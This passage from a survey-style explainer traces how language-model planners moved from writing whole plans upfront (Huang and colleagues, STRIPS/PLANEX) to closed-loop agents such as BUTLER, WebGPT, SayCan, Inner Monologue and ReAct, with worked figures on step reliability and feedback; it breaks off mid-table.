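### Models that write the steps unprompted

Nye and colleagues had suggested teaching models to use a scratchpad by reinforcement learning. The model would work out its own method and be rewarded for correct answers, with a smaller reward for longer scratchpads. Developers have since trained reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family, that write out long reasoning before they answer, even without being prompted to.

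A prompt has less to add when a model already reasons at length. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with either a plain step-by-step instruction or the Plan-and-Solve prompt. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with unusual numbers, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% of problems with the first and 71.0% with the second. On 500 harder maths problems, it scored 99.0% with both. These figures count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right, which can hide small differences. Both prompts ask for steps, so the comparison measures only what the request for a plan adds. The step-by-step request probably adds little for a model that already writes over 4,000 tokens on such problems, though it may still help models without a built-in reasoning stage.

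The form of the input had a larger effect, mainly on the number of tokens used. Struppek and colleagues had another model reduce each problem to a short list of its facts and gave Qwen3 only the list. The 32-billion-parameter model again solved 99.0% of the 500 problems, with about half as many tokens, which is good evidence that it needed only the facts in the question.

One GSM-Hard problem shows how a reasoning model can respond to an implausible number. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with 4,933,828 and sells the rest at $2 each. The question is how much she earns. Given the full problem, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 treated the muffin figure as a possible typo and considered 49, 493 and 4.933828 eggs, among other readings. After 6,401 tokens it settled on 4.933828 and answered $16.13, with a note that it wasn't fully confident. Given the list of facts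 and an instruction to use nothing else, it answered −$9,867,630, which is what the arithmetic yields.

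## Why did early researchers ask for the whole plan at once?

Researchers stated only some of their reasons for having a language model write its whole plan before acting. Other likely reasons can be inferred from the datasets, software and prices they had to work with. Several of these inferences are weaker than they look, because other researchers were building closed-loop agents under the same conditions.

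### Testing what a frozen model already contained

Huang and colleagues said they asked for the whole plan at once because they wanted to know whether a pretrained model already has enough knowledge of everyday tasks to plan them without further training. Feedback from the simulator would have made this harder to judge, since if a planner fails, reads an error message and then succeeds, the message helped it succeed.

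Huang and colleagues sampled several plans per task but allowed themselves to run only one. Running them all and keeping one that worked would have meant "probing the environment for privileged information". They compared their set-up to the way VirtualHome's crowd workers had written programs, by imagining a home they couldn't see. Researchers testing Codex on programming problems, by contrast, could sample many programs and keep whichever passed the most unit tests.

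This rule forbids trying out several plans, but it doesn't obviously forbid reading the result of each step. Huang and colleagues never argue that an agent that read those results would perform worse, and they list the lack of feedback as a limitation of their work. Their reason therefore explains the design of one experiment but doesn't support planning first as a way to get tasks done.

Earlier researchers had found that in Room-to-Room, where an agent follows written directions through a building, models with only the text or only the images often did nearly as well as models with both. In 2020, Jansen therefore tested how well a model could do with text alone on ALFRED's household tasks, which also involve handling objects.

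### Reference plans that made scoring easy

ALFRED and VirtualHome both came with reference plans, so a researcher could mark a model's plan without running it. Nobody gives this as a motive, so it is an inference, but the early studies leaned on it heavily. Jansen never ran a plan at all. Huang and colleagues did run theirs to measure executability, but outside their main comparisons they estimated correctness from the overlap with a human-written program:

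overlap(A, B) = LCS(A, B) / max(length of A, length of B)

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the largest number of steps that appear in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. One VirtualHome program for relaxing on the sofa has seven steps: walk to the living room, walk to the television, find the television, find the sofa, sit on the sofa, turn to the television, watch it. Suppose a model writes five: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on the sofa, watch the television. Three steps match in order, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, although the model's plan is arguably better because it turns the television on.

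Even programs that people wrote for the same task never overlapped by more than 0.489. Translated GPT-3 scored 0.24, and a smaller GPT-3 that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on VirtualHome programs scored 0.34. These scores can rank methods only roughly. Jansen's exact matching was stricter. Among 100 faulty plans, 7% included an extra step that did no harm and 5% swapped the order of independent steps. A robot following those plans would probably have completed the task. In 22%, an extra or missing step shifted the later commands out of position, so correct commands counted as errors.

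An interleaved agent needs an environment that can respond to any action, including those missing from a file of reference plans. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld partly to supply such an environment, because earlier work on following instructions had typically relied on fixed collections of recorded demonstrations. Reference plans made it convenient to ask for the whole plan first, but by 2022 researchers could also have used ALFWorld, or VirtualHome itself, to test a prompted agent in a loop.

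### Symbolic planning, and the monitor that came with it

Long before language models, AI researchers used "planning" to mean working out a sequence of actions in advance. The best-known early planning program ran on Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the robot got its name because its camera shook so much when it moved.

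Shakey's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It kept a model of the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room 1". It described each action by its preconditions, the statements it removes from the model and the statements it adds. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give this description of going through a door:

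| Part | Go through door d from room r1 to room r2 |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is in r1, and d connects r1 to r2 |
| Statements removed | The robot's current room |
| Statements added | The robot is in r2 |

Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door connects the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Pushing the box through the door would achieve it, but the robot must first be in room 2, which it can reach through the same door. The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box into room 1. STRIPS works out these steps using its model of the rooms, so the whole plan exists before the robot moves.

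A separate program, PLANEX, then carried out the plan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how it used "kernels". A kernel is the set of statements that must be true at a given point for the rest of the plan to work. For a plan with n actions,

K_(n+1) = the statements that prove the goal

K_i = P_i ∪ (K_(i+1) − A_i)

P_i is the set of statements that prove the preconditions of action i, and A_i is the set of statements that action i adds. The box plan has two actions, so it has three kernels.

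| Kernel | What has to be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| K_3 | The box is in room 1 | Stops, because the task is complete |
| K_2 | The box and the robot are in room 2, and door 1 connects the rooms | Pushes the box through the door |
| K_1 | The box is in room 2, the robot is in room 1, and door 1 connects the rooms | Sends the robot through the door |

Before every step, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and acts on the first one that holds. If someone has already moved the box to room 1, K_3 holds and the robot stays where it is. If the push fails to move the box, K_2 still holds and PLANEX repeats the push. If no kernel holds, STRIPS writes a new plan.

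Fikes also traces a longer example, though it is an expected run rather than a record of a real one. STRIPS makes a six-step plan to push three boxes together. The robot's model has three mistakes: it puts box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box, and marks a closed door as open.

1. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the missing box, takes a picture and adds the box to its model. PLANEX repeats the step, this time avoiding the obstacle.
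2. The robot arrives where box 1 should be and finds nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the model, which now has box 1 next to box 2. PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together.
3. The robot reaches the door to the next room and finds it closed. No kernel holds, so STRIPS writes a five-step detour through two other doors.
4. With box 3 back in the first room, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the final push.

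Shakey planned in advance but carried out its plans in a closed loop. Fikes and Nilsson explain that a step's result often differed from the planner's prediction because of faults in the robot's model or machinery. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) made closed-loop execution a requirement for any robot whose software can't fully model its surroundings. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) suggested that linear sequences of actions in static environments might one day be called "simple" plans.

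Shakey's designers assumed that replanning took a lot of computation, so they built PLANEX to favor the existing plan. In the 1972 experiments, STRIPS took over 12 minutes to find one seven-step plan. A language model can write a new plan in seconds, so by 2022 this reason for keeping an old plan had largely disappeared.

This tradition's influence on language-model planners is an inference. Huang and colleagues mention formal logic only when discussing older systems that needed many hand-written rules. But the tradition shaped the environments they and others used. VirtualHome checks each step against preconditions, and ALFWorld describes its rooms in PDDL, a planning language that grew out of the STRIPS notation. Researchers who used these environments inherited the idea of a plan as a list of actions with preconditions, but had to build an execution monitor themselves if they wanted one.

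### A controller that carries out each step

Huang and colleagues also explicitly assume that some low-level controller can execute a step such as "grab cup". They chose to study which steps to take, and noted that learning the movements themselves would probably need training data from the specific environment. Shakey's software had a similar division. Nilsson's project report, *Shakey the Robot* (1984), has separate chapters for low-level actions, intermediate-level actions and STRIPS.

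If every step succeeds, there is little to report back, and an open-loop plan loses nothing. Shridhar and colleagues' tests of BUTLER in the simulated 3D household show how many failures this assumption ignores. With an ordinary object detector and path-finder, BUTLER completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones. When the researchers gave it perfect object detection and let it jump straight to its destination, it completed 37% and 26%. Imperfect perception and movement together therefore prevented about half of the tasks BUTLER could otherwise have completed in familiar rooms and more than half in new ones, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

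Relying on a controller made feedback easier to overlook, but it didn't rule feedback out. BUTLER had a controller and still read the result of each command.

### Turning the world into text

A language model can take a kitchen into account only if something describes the kitchen in words. BUTLER needed an object detector, trained on images from ALFRED's homes, and put the detector's output into sentence templates such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". When a command failed, the reply was "Nothing happens", which Shridhar and colleagues acknowledge gives no useful information about what went wrong. Their agent tended to repeat failed commands, so they had it generate alternative wordings after a failure.

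Web pages also need to be converted to text. WebGPT, a question-answering system from OpenAI, used a text-only browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wrote software that simplified each page, numbered its links, replaced images with their written descriptions and extracted the text of PDF files.

This difficulty may have pushed researchers towards planning first, though this is an inference. Older planning research offers a parallel. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a planning system that could monitor and revise its plans. It assumed that new information already arrived as logical statements, so the system did not have to interpret sensor readings.

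This explanation fits physical robots better than simulators. VirtualHome already records every object in the home and its state, so a short program could have turned that record into sentences. Gramopadhye and Szafir later did something close to this when they gave the planner a list of objects and their positions.

### Short context windows and metered calls

The small amount of text that early models could handle at once may also have mattered, though none of the planning papers gives this as a reason. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it could handle 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, including both the prompt and the output. A ten-step plan uses very little of that, but a trajectory can fill it with lists of objects or the text of web pages.

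Access to GPT-3 was limited and cost money. Developers used the model through OpenAI's API, which let a program send it text and get a continuation back, and which had a waiting list until 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). The first paid plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens and 8 cents for every further 1,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap*. OpenAI later charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, then cut the price to 2 cents on 1 September 2022 (Angela, 2022, *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*). In 2023 its newer gpt-3.5-turbo cost 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens (OpenAI, *Language models*).

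An interleaved agent costs more to run because it resends its growing record at every step. At 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, a call that filled the context window cost about 12 cents, so 50 such calls on one household task would have cost about $6. Most attempts would have been shorter and cheaper, but an experiment requires many attempts.

But cost can't have been decisive for Huang and colleagues. Their full method called the model again for every step, and its plans with GPT-3 averaged about seven steps. Adding each step's result to the next prompt would have made the prompts longer without requiring more calls. ReAct ran mainly on Google's PaLM, so OpenAI's price cut a month earlier doesn't explain its timing either.

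The API also had no built-in way for a model to request a tool until OpenAI added a format for tool calls in June 2023. Before that, a developer had to write a program that recognised commands in the model's ordinary text, and had to stop the model before it made up a result for its own command. This was inconvenient but feasible. WebGPT's commands, for example, were short phrases such as "Search" followed by a query, and the browser treated any other output as an invalid action.

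### Agents that already read their results

BUTLER and another closed-loop agent, which played text adventure games, appeared in October 2020. These dates don't support the usual account that researchers preferred upfront plans until ReAct showed them the value of feedback in October 2022.

In those games a player reads a description and types a command. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained a small GPT-2 to suggest sensible commands. They used transcripts of people playing 590 games, which gave 223,527 examples of a situation and the command a player typed. The model, CALM (Contextual Action Language Model), proposes 30 commands based on the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation. A second network, trained by reinforcement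 learning on the game's score, chooses among them.

In *Zork I*, there is a living room with a rug. One of the actions CALM suggests there is "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor. There is no reason to include the trapdoor in a plan written at the start of the game, because the opening description doesn't mention it.

Yao, Rao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 games that were not in its training data. Its average score was 69% higher than the best previous method that didn't get a list of valid commands from the game. The network that chose among CALM's suggestions practised on each test game, for a million steps in total, so only the suggestions carried over to new games.

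Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, removed the second network. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on ALFWorld's 3,553 expert demonstrations, which alternate observations and commands, and trained it to predict only the commands. At each step the model received the goal, the first observation and as much recent history as fit in its context window, and it produced a command without writing any reasoning.

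| Agent in ALFWorld's text version | Demonstrations | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER | about 50,000 guided attempts | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-2 | 42 | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-2, then trained on its own successes | 42 | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 3,553 | 91% | 95% |

The model solved 95% of tasks in new rooms, a year and a half before ReAct. Part of that success came from wording the goals in fixed templates. When people phrased the goals in their own words, the rate in new rooms fell to 57%. Still, the GPT-2 result is strong evidence that the closed loop was known and could work in 2021. Pretraining seems to have mattered a great deal, since an earlier model that Shridhar and colleagues trained without it, on the full set of demonstrations, solved only 9% of tasks in new rooms.

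WebGPT applied the same idea to the web in December 2021. At each step, a fine-tuned GPT-3 received a written summary of the question, its past actions and the text on the current page, and replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. The summary was the model's only memory between steps, which kept the record short enough to fit in its context window. When the model had enough quotations, it wrote an answer that cited them. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

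All four systems depended on training for their particular environment, and for WebGPT that training took a lot of human labor. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people browsing, at around 15 minutes each (some 1,550 hours in total), and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, at around 10 minutes each. They explain that a model with only ordinary pretraining couldn't have used the browser because it wouldn't know the format of the commands. Micheli and Fleuret similarly found that CALM couldn't produce valid commands in ALFWorld without further training.

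Few-shot prompting was another way to convey the format. Micheli and Fleuret suggested at the end of their paper that language models might soon solve text environments "with only a few demonstrations for priming".

### The order in which the designs appeared

With frozen, prompted models, planning without feedback came first. Huang and colleagues' household planner appeared in January 2022, and prompted models with increasing amounts of feedback followed within the year. SayCan (April 2022) chose a robot's next skill by combining a language model's judgement of which skill would help with a learned estimate of which would succeed from the robot's current position. Inner Monologue (July 2022) gave the language model written reports of what had happened. Wenlong Huang led both this study and the January one, so the lack of feedback in January probably reflected the question he was asking then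 rather than a settled preference. Shunyu Yao likewise led both CALM and ReAct.

The table also includes ReWOO (May 2023), which writes all its tool calls before running any of them. "Results" means results that reach the system before it chooses its next action, and "training" means training on the task or environment.

| Date | System | Written reasoning | Full plan first | Results | Training |
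|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | GPT-2 planner, Jansen | no | yes | no | reference plans |
| Oct 2020 | BUTLER, Shridhar and colleagues | no | no | yes | expert program |
| Oct 2020 | CALM, Yao, Rao and colleagues | no | no | yes | game transcripts and scores |
| Apr 2021 | GPT-2 agent, Micheli and Fleuret | no | no | yes | expert demonstrations |
| Nov 2021 | Scratchpads, Nye and colleagues | yes | no | no | worked solutions |
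| Dec 2021 | WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | no | no | yes | human browsing and ratings |
| Jan 2022 | Household planner, Huang and colleagues | no | yes | no | none |
| Jan 2022 | Chain of thought, Wei and colleagues | yes | no | no | none |
| Apr 2022 | SayCan | no | no | through the success estimates only | robot skills only |
| Jul 2022 | Inner Monologue | little | no | yes | robot skills only |
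| Sep 2022 | ProgPrompt and Code as Policies | no | yes, as code | only where the code checks | none |
| Oct 2022 | ReAct | yes | at most an outline | yes | none in the main tests |
| Mar 2023 | HuggingGPT | no | yes | no | none |
| May 2023 | Plan-and-Solve, Wang and colleagues | yes | yes, for a written solution | no | none |
| May 2023 | ReWOO | yes | yes | only for the final answer | none in the main tests |

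It is unclear from the dates whether a prompted loop would have worked earlier. The GPT-3 of 2020 could imitate a format from a few examples, but it had not been trained to follow instructions, and a single malformed command can make a long task fail. Later GPT-3 models, including those available when ReAct appeared, had been trained to follow instructions. The delay may therefore be partly due to the wait for better models, as well as to the questions researchers chose to ask.

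## What happened when plans were carried out by robots?

The January 2022 household planner was designed on the assumption that a controller could carry out each step of the plan. A real robot drops objects and misjudges distances, so every step has some chance of failing, and a fixed plan becomes more likely to fail with each added step.

### The arithmetic of a fixed plan

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

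P(no retries) = p^n

Ten steps that each work 90% of the time all work 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. If the robot notices every failure and tries that step once more, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time:

P(one retry) = (1 − (1 − p)²)^n = 0.99^10 = 90%

The retry depends on someone or something noticing the failure. The middle column below assumes that the robot notices half of them.

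| Steps, each 90% reliable | No retries | One retry, half of failures noticed | One retry, every failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 82% |

These figures assume that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect any other. Robots break this assumption in several ways. A block that is too heavy for the gripper will still be too heavy on the second try. If half of all failures are like that, a ten-step plan with one retry succeeds 57% of the time, even if the robot notices every failure. Each step also affects the next. *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark of robot skills, tests each skill from several starting states because the robot's starting position affects how well it does.

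When a language model retries a failed task, the failed attempt stays in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this as a higher error rate per step on the next attempt. But dependence between steps can also make a plan safer than the formula suggests. If a robot always fails in one kitchen out of ten and never fails in the other nine, each step succeeds 90% of the time and so does the whole plan, though retrying doesn't help.

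Noticing mistakes is hard even for software agents, which receive their results as text. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in general, but it does show that a model can receive a result and fail to respond to it.

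### SayCan: what would help, and what would work

In SayCan (April 2022), a frozen language model chose the next step for a mobile robot with one arm, working in an office kitchen. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the robot a list of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". The model never writes a step freely. A program asks it how probable each description is as the next item in the plan, then combines that with an estimate of whether the skill can succeed from where the robot now is:

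chosen skill = the π that maximises p(c_π | s_n, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i, ℓ_0, …, ℓ_(n−1))

Here π is a skill, ℓ_π is its description, i is the user's instruction, and ℓ_0 to ℓ_(n−1) are the descriptions of the skills chosen so far. The second factor comes from the language model. The first is the probability that the skill completes (c_π) from the current state s_n. For picking things up, it comes from a value function, a network that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to predict success from the robot's camera image. They rescaled its output v so that 0.2 or less counts as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain:

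p = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The other skills used simpler scoring rules. A "go to" skill got a score based on distance, "put down" always got 1, and "done" got 0.1.

Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and no sponge is in view. With illustrative numbers, the value function returns 0.23 for picking up a sponge, which rescales to 0.1.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
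|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, but "find a sponge" ranks first once the language model's scores are multiplied by the value function's. The robot drives to the sponge, the program adds "find a sponge" to the prompt, and the scoring starts again. With the sponge in view, the value function might return 0.47 for "pick up the sponge", which rescales to 0.9, and that action now has the highest product.

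### Right plans and finished tasks

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions using the language model PaLM, first in a mock kitchen where the robot had practised its skills and then in a real one. Three raters judged whether the chosen skills would satisfy the instruction, and three judged whether the robot's behaviour did satisfy it. Two votes out of three counted as success. The table shows four of the seven families of instructions and the total.

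| Instructions | Number | Mock kitchen: right plan | Mock kitchen: task done | Real kitchen: right plan | Real kitchen: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out by the user | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Dependent on the robot's current state | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
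| All seven families | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Moving to the real kitchen barely changed planning but lowered the execution success rate by 14 percentage points. With spelled-out instructions, the plans were as good as before, but the robot finished about half as many tasks. The gap was widest for drawer requests. All 21 plans were right, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks, often failing because it didn't open the drawer far enough.

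The value function helped the planning too. The language model alone chose a correct plan for 67% of instructions, and for 74% when it wrote steps freely and a program matched them to the nearest skill, much as in the January planner. The difference was largest for instructions that depend on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot is already holding it. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, against 18% and 36% for the two alternatives, though the percentages are rough because there were only 11 such instructions. A better language model also helped. With FLAN, the model in the first version of the paper, SayCan planned 70% of instructions correctly and completed 61%.

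*RT-1* (2022), which introduced a new model for controlling robots, shows the effect of execution more clearly because it keeps SayCan's planner and changes only the skills that carry out the plans. On the 15 long instructions, which average 9.6 steps, the planner produced correct plans 87% of the time with each of the three sets of skills, in both a familiar kitchen and a new one.

| Model controlling the arm | Right plan | Done, familiar kitchen | Done, new kitchen |
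|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 87% | 33% | 0% |
| BC-Z | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 87% | 67% | 67% |

The formula from the start of the section can also be used to estimate the reliability of each step from the share of tasks finished. A planning success rate of 87% on 15 instructions means 13 correct plans. BC-Z finished 8 tasks in the familiar kitchen, so if all 8 had correct plans, it carried out 8 of the 13, or 62%. Over 9.6 equally reliable steps, that implies about 95% reliability per step. In the new kitchen it finished 2 of 13, which implies about 82% per step. A 13-point drop in reliability per step therefore cut the number of finished tasks by three quarters. The steps aren't really equal, since only 2.4 of them on average involve handling an object, but the calculation shows why long plans often fail when each skill is only moderately reliable.

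### What the language model never hears

SayCan is only partly closed loop. Before choosing each skill, it uses the current state, s_n, to estimate whether the skill would succeed, and multiplies that estimate by a score from the language model. The language model's score depends on the instruction and the names of the skills already chosen, but not on the state. SayCan adds each chosen skill's name to the prompt whether or not the skill worked.

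If the robot closes its gripper beside the sponge and lifts nothing, the prompt still lists "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", as it would after a successful grasp. The language model therefore gives a high probability to "bring it to you" and a low one to picking up the sponge again. The value function may correctly estimate that the robot could pick up the sponge, but that estimate has to outweigh the low probability from the language model. Driving to the user is easy, so its estimated success is high, and the robot is likely to arrive empty-handed.

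Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails after the value function has rated it highly. The value function raises p, the chance that a step succeeds, by steering the robot away from steps that can't work, but it does little to help the robot retry a step that fails.

### Inner Monologue: writing the results into the prompt

Three months later, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, added the missing information. After each skill, a program writes what happened into the language model's prompt, and the model chooses the next step from a text that includes it. They tried several kinds of feedback:

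- **Success:** whether the last skill worked.
- **Objects:** which objects are visible now.
- **Scene:** which parts of the goal the robot has achieved so far.
- **Human:** a person's answer to a question that the model asks.

The model needed no further training, because the worked examples in its prompt included failures. In one, the robot tries to pick up a sponge, is told twice that it has failed, and succeeds on the third try. In another, it goes to fetch water, is told that only tea, grapefruit soda and kettle chips are there, and takes the soda.

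In one set of experiments, Huang, Xia and colleagues used a real robot arm with a suction gripper above a table. In the first task, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. The upper block hid the lower one, so a planner that used only one view of the table detected two loose blocks and planned a single move. In the second task, the robot had to sort fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate onto separate plates. They added random error to the arm's aim so that some grasps would fail, and ran each task ten times with each kind of feedback.

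| What the language model receives | Stacking | Sorting | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, once at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Objects after every step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success after every step | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Objects and success after every step | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Hidden objects and missed grasps seem to have been separate obstacles, and a run had to get past both to succeed. Success signals, which reveal missed grasps, double the success rate whether or not the object list is kept up to date (from 20% to 40% without updates, and from 45% to 90% with them). Updating the object list, which reveals hidden objects, multiplies the rate by 2.25 with or without success signals. With 20 runs per row, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97% for the 90% result, and from about 8% to 42% for the 20% result. The size of the combined gain is therefore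 uncertain, but there is little doubt that the feedback helped.

A simulated version of the table, with eight tasks and 50 runs of each, gave a less dramatic picture. The language model with only an object list averaged 38% across the eight tasks. Success signals raised that to 43%, and a running list of achieved sub-goals raised it to 51%. Putting blocks in bowls of the same colour improved from 56% to 82%, while stacking all the blocks in a given corner or side went from 0% to 6%. The feedback couldn't make up for an arm that was bad at stacking. The sub-goal version also had the model write a short "thought" after each observation, so its lead isn't purely an effect of the feedback. (Yao and colleagues later compared ReAct with prompts in the style of Inner Monologue.)

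### The kitchen again, with people in the way

Huang, Xia and colleagues then ran experiments in the kitchen used for SayCan. They kept SayCan's value functions and added feedback to the prompt. In some runs, people interfered to make a skill fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success signals | With success signals and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undisturbed** | | | |
| Picking up items | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
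| Fetching and throwing away | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| **Disturbed** | | | |
| Picking up items | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and throwing away | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All runs** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan's near-zero scores under disturbance are expected from its design. A forced failure is not recorded in the prompt, so SayCan continues the plan without the object. The overall rise from 30.8% to 60.4% therefore depends partly on how many runs people disturbed. In undisturbed runs, full feedback added 17 to 25 points.

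The samples are small here too. The 120 kitchen runs are split among three systems, about 40 for each, and a 12.5% success rate would match one success in eight attempts. Across all runs, the 30-point difference between SayCan and the full system has a margin of error of about 20 points. Single rows of the table can't support fine comparisons.

The source of the feedback also matters. In simulation, a script read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator. In the kitchen, a person listed the objects that the robot could see, while the success signals came from trained networks. One network compared images from before and after a skill to judge whether it had worked, and a second had to pick that same skill as the best explanation of the change. The middle column, at 48.7% overall, is therefore the better guide to what the kitchen system could do unaided. Huang, Xia and colleagues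 tried two ready-made object detectors on ten kitchen episodes, and the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects. The real tabletop results are stronger evidence of what a robot could do unaided, because their feedback was automatic throughout.

Feedback can also be wrong. A false report of failure makes the robot repeat finished work, and a false report of success hides the failure. Sometimes the language model ignored the feedback and asked for objects that weren't there. Feedback that reports only whether an action succeeded also leaves out why it failed. In one demonstration, Huang, Xia and colleagues made a purple block too heavy for the robot to lift. Retrying could not have worked, but when a person told the model about the weight, it proposed finding a lighter block.

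Researchers are still working on how to detect robot failures. *Foresight* (2026) develops a failure detector for long manipulation tasks and tests it on some that are still hard for robots. In one, a simulated arm must take a screwdriver and a cup out of a drawer, and the model controlling the arm succeeded in 15% of 59 attempts.

### When the mistake comes before the failure

Feedback on the last step is of limited use if the cause of a failure lies several steps back. In *Text2Motion*, Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023) tested their own versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue on six tabletop tasks. In some, a robot has to pick up a hook, use it to pull a distant block closer, and then lift the block. Where the robot grips the hook determines whether it can reach the block later, but picking up the hook counts as a success wherever the robot grips it.

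On the first two tasks, the SayCan and Inner Monologue versions both completed 50% to 80% of the sub-goals but less than 20% of the tasks. The Inner Monologue version did about as well as the SayCan version, although it received a description of every state the robot reached and the SayCan version received only the first. Lin and colleagues' method uses learned models to predict the state after each skill, and chooses the grip that gives the whole sequence the best chance of success. It succeeded in 82% of runs, against 13% for the earlier methods, even though only the earlier methods could choose new skills during the task.

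The result shows that using feedback to choose one step at a time isn't enough for this kind of task. It doesn't show that written feedback is useless in general, because Lin and colleagues designed the tasks to contain such dependencies, and their method needs to know every object's position beforehand.

The robot experiments also left out most of the searching that a household task requires. Wu, Min and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* that SayCan was given all the available objects at the start and that Inner Monologue's tests were limited to a single table, although its kitchen runs went beyond one table. To cut lettuce in a real room, a robot first has to find a knife, just as the agent in the ALFWorld example had to find the mug.

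## How did ReAct interleave reasoning with action, and was the interleaving what helped?

In the Inner Monologue experiments, a program wrote the result of each step into the prompt, but the language model wrote little besides the next step. Chain of thought produced plenty of written reasoning but included no such results. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues put written reasoning and the results of actions into one prompt and called the method ReAct, for reasoning and acting. They tested it on factual questions, household tasks and online shopping.

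### Thoughts as actions

An agent normally chooses each action from a set A that the environment accepts, such as "open fridge 1". ReAct enlarges that set:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text. If the model picks something from A, it gets an observation back. If it picks something from L, it has written a thought and gets none. The context c_t therefore grows in two ways:

after an action: c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t, o_(t+1))

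after a thought: c_(t+1) = (c_t, â_t)

A thought adds no new information about the world, but it can still help because the right action may depend on the context in a way that is too complicated to work out in one step. Scratchpads help with arithmetic for the same reason. In one of Yao and colleagues' household examples, an agent without thoughts goes to a sink that holds no pepper shaker and keeps issuing commands as if the shaker were there, even though the observation that should stop it is already in its context.

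The space of possible language, L, is unlimited, so an agent could hardly learn to use it by trial and error. Yao and colleagues used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that already wrote good English, without further training, and wrote the worked examples themselves. The annotators typed their thoughts on top of the actions they had taken. For factual questions, a thought comes before every action. Household and shopping tasks can involve dozens of actions, so their examples contain only a few thoughts, and the model decides when to write one.

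### One question, four look-ups

For HotpotQA, the model receives a question and three commands. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if no article has that name. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. "Finish" submits the answer. Yao and colleagues kept these tools weaker than the best search systems of the time so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

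One of the worked examples in the ReAct paper asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is a period of mountain building. The thoughts and observations are shortened here.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
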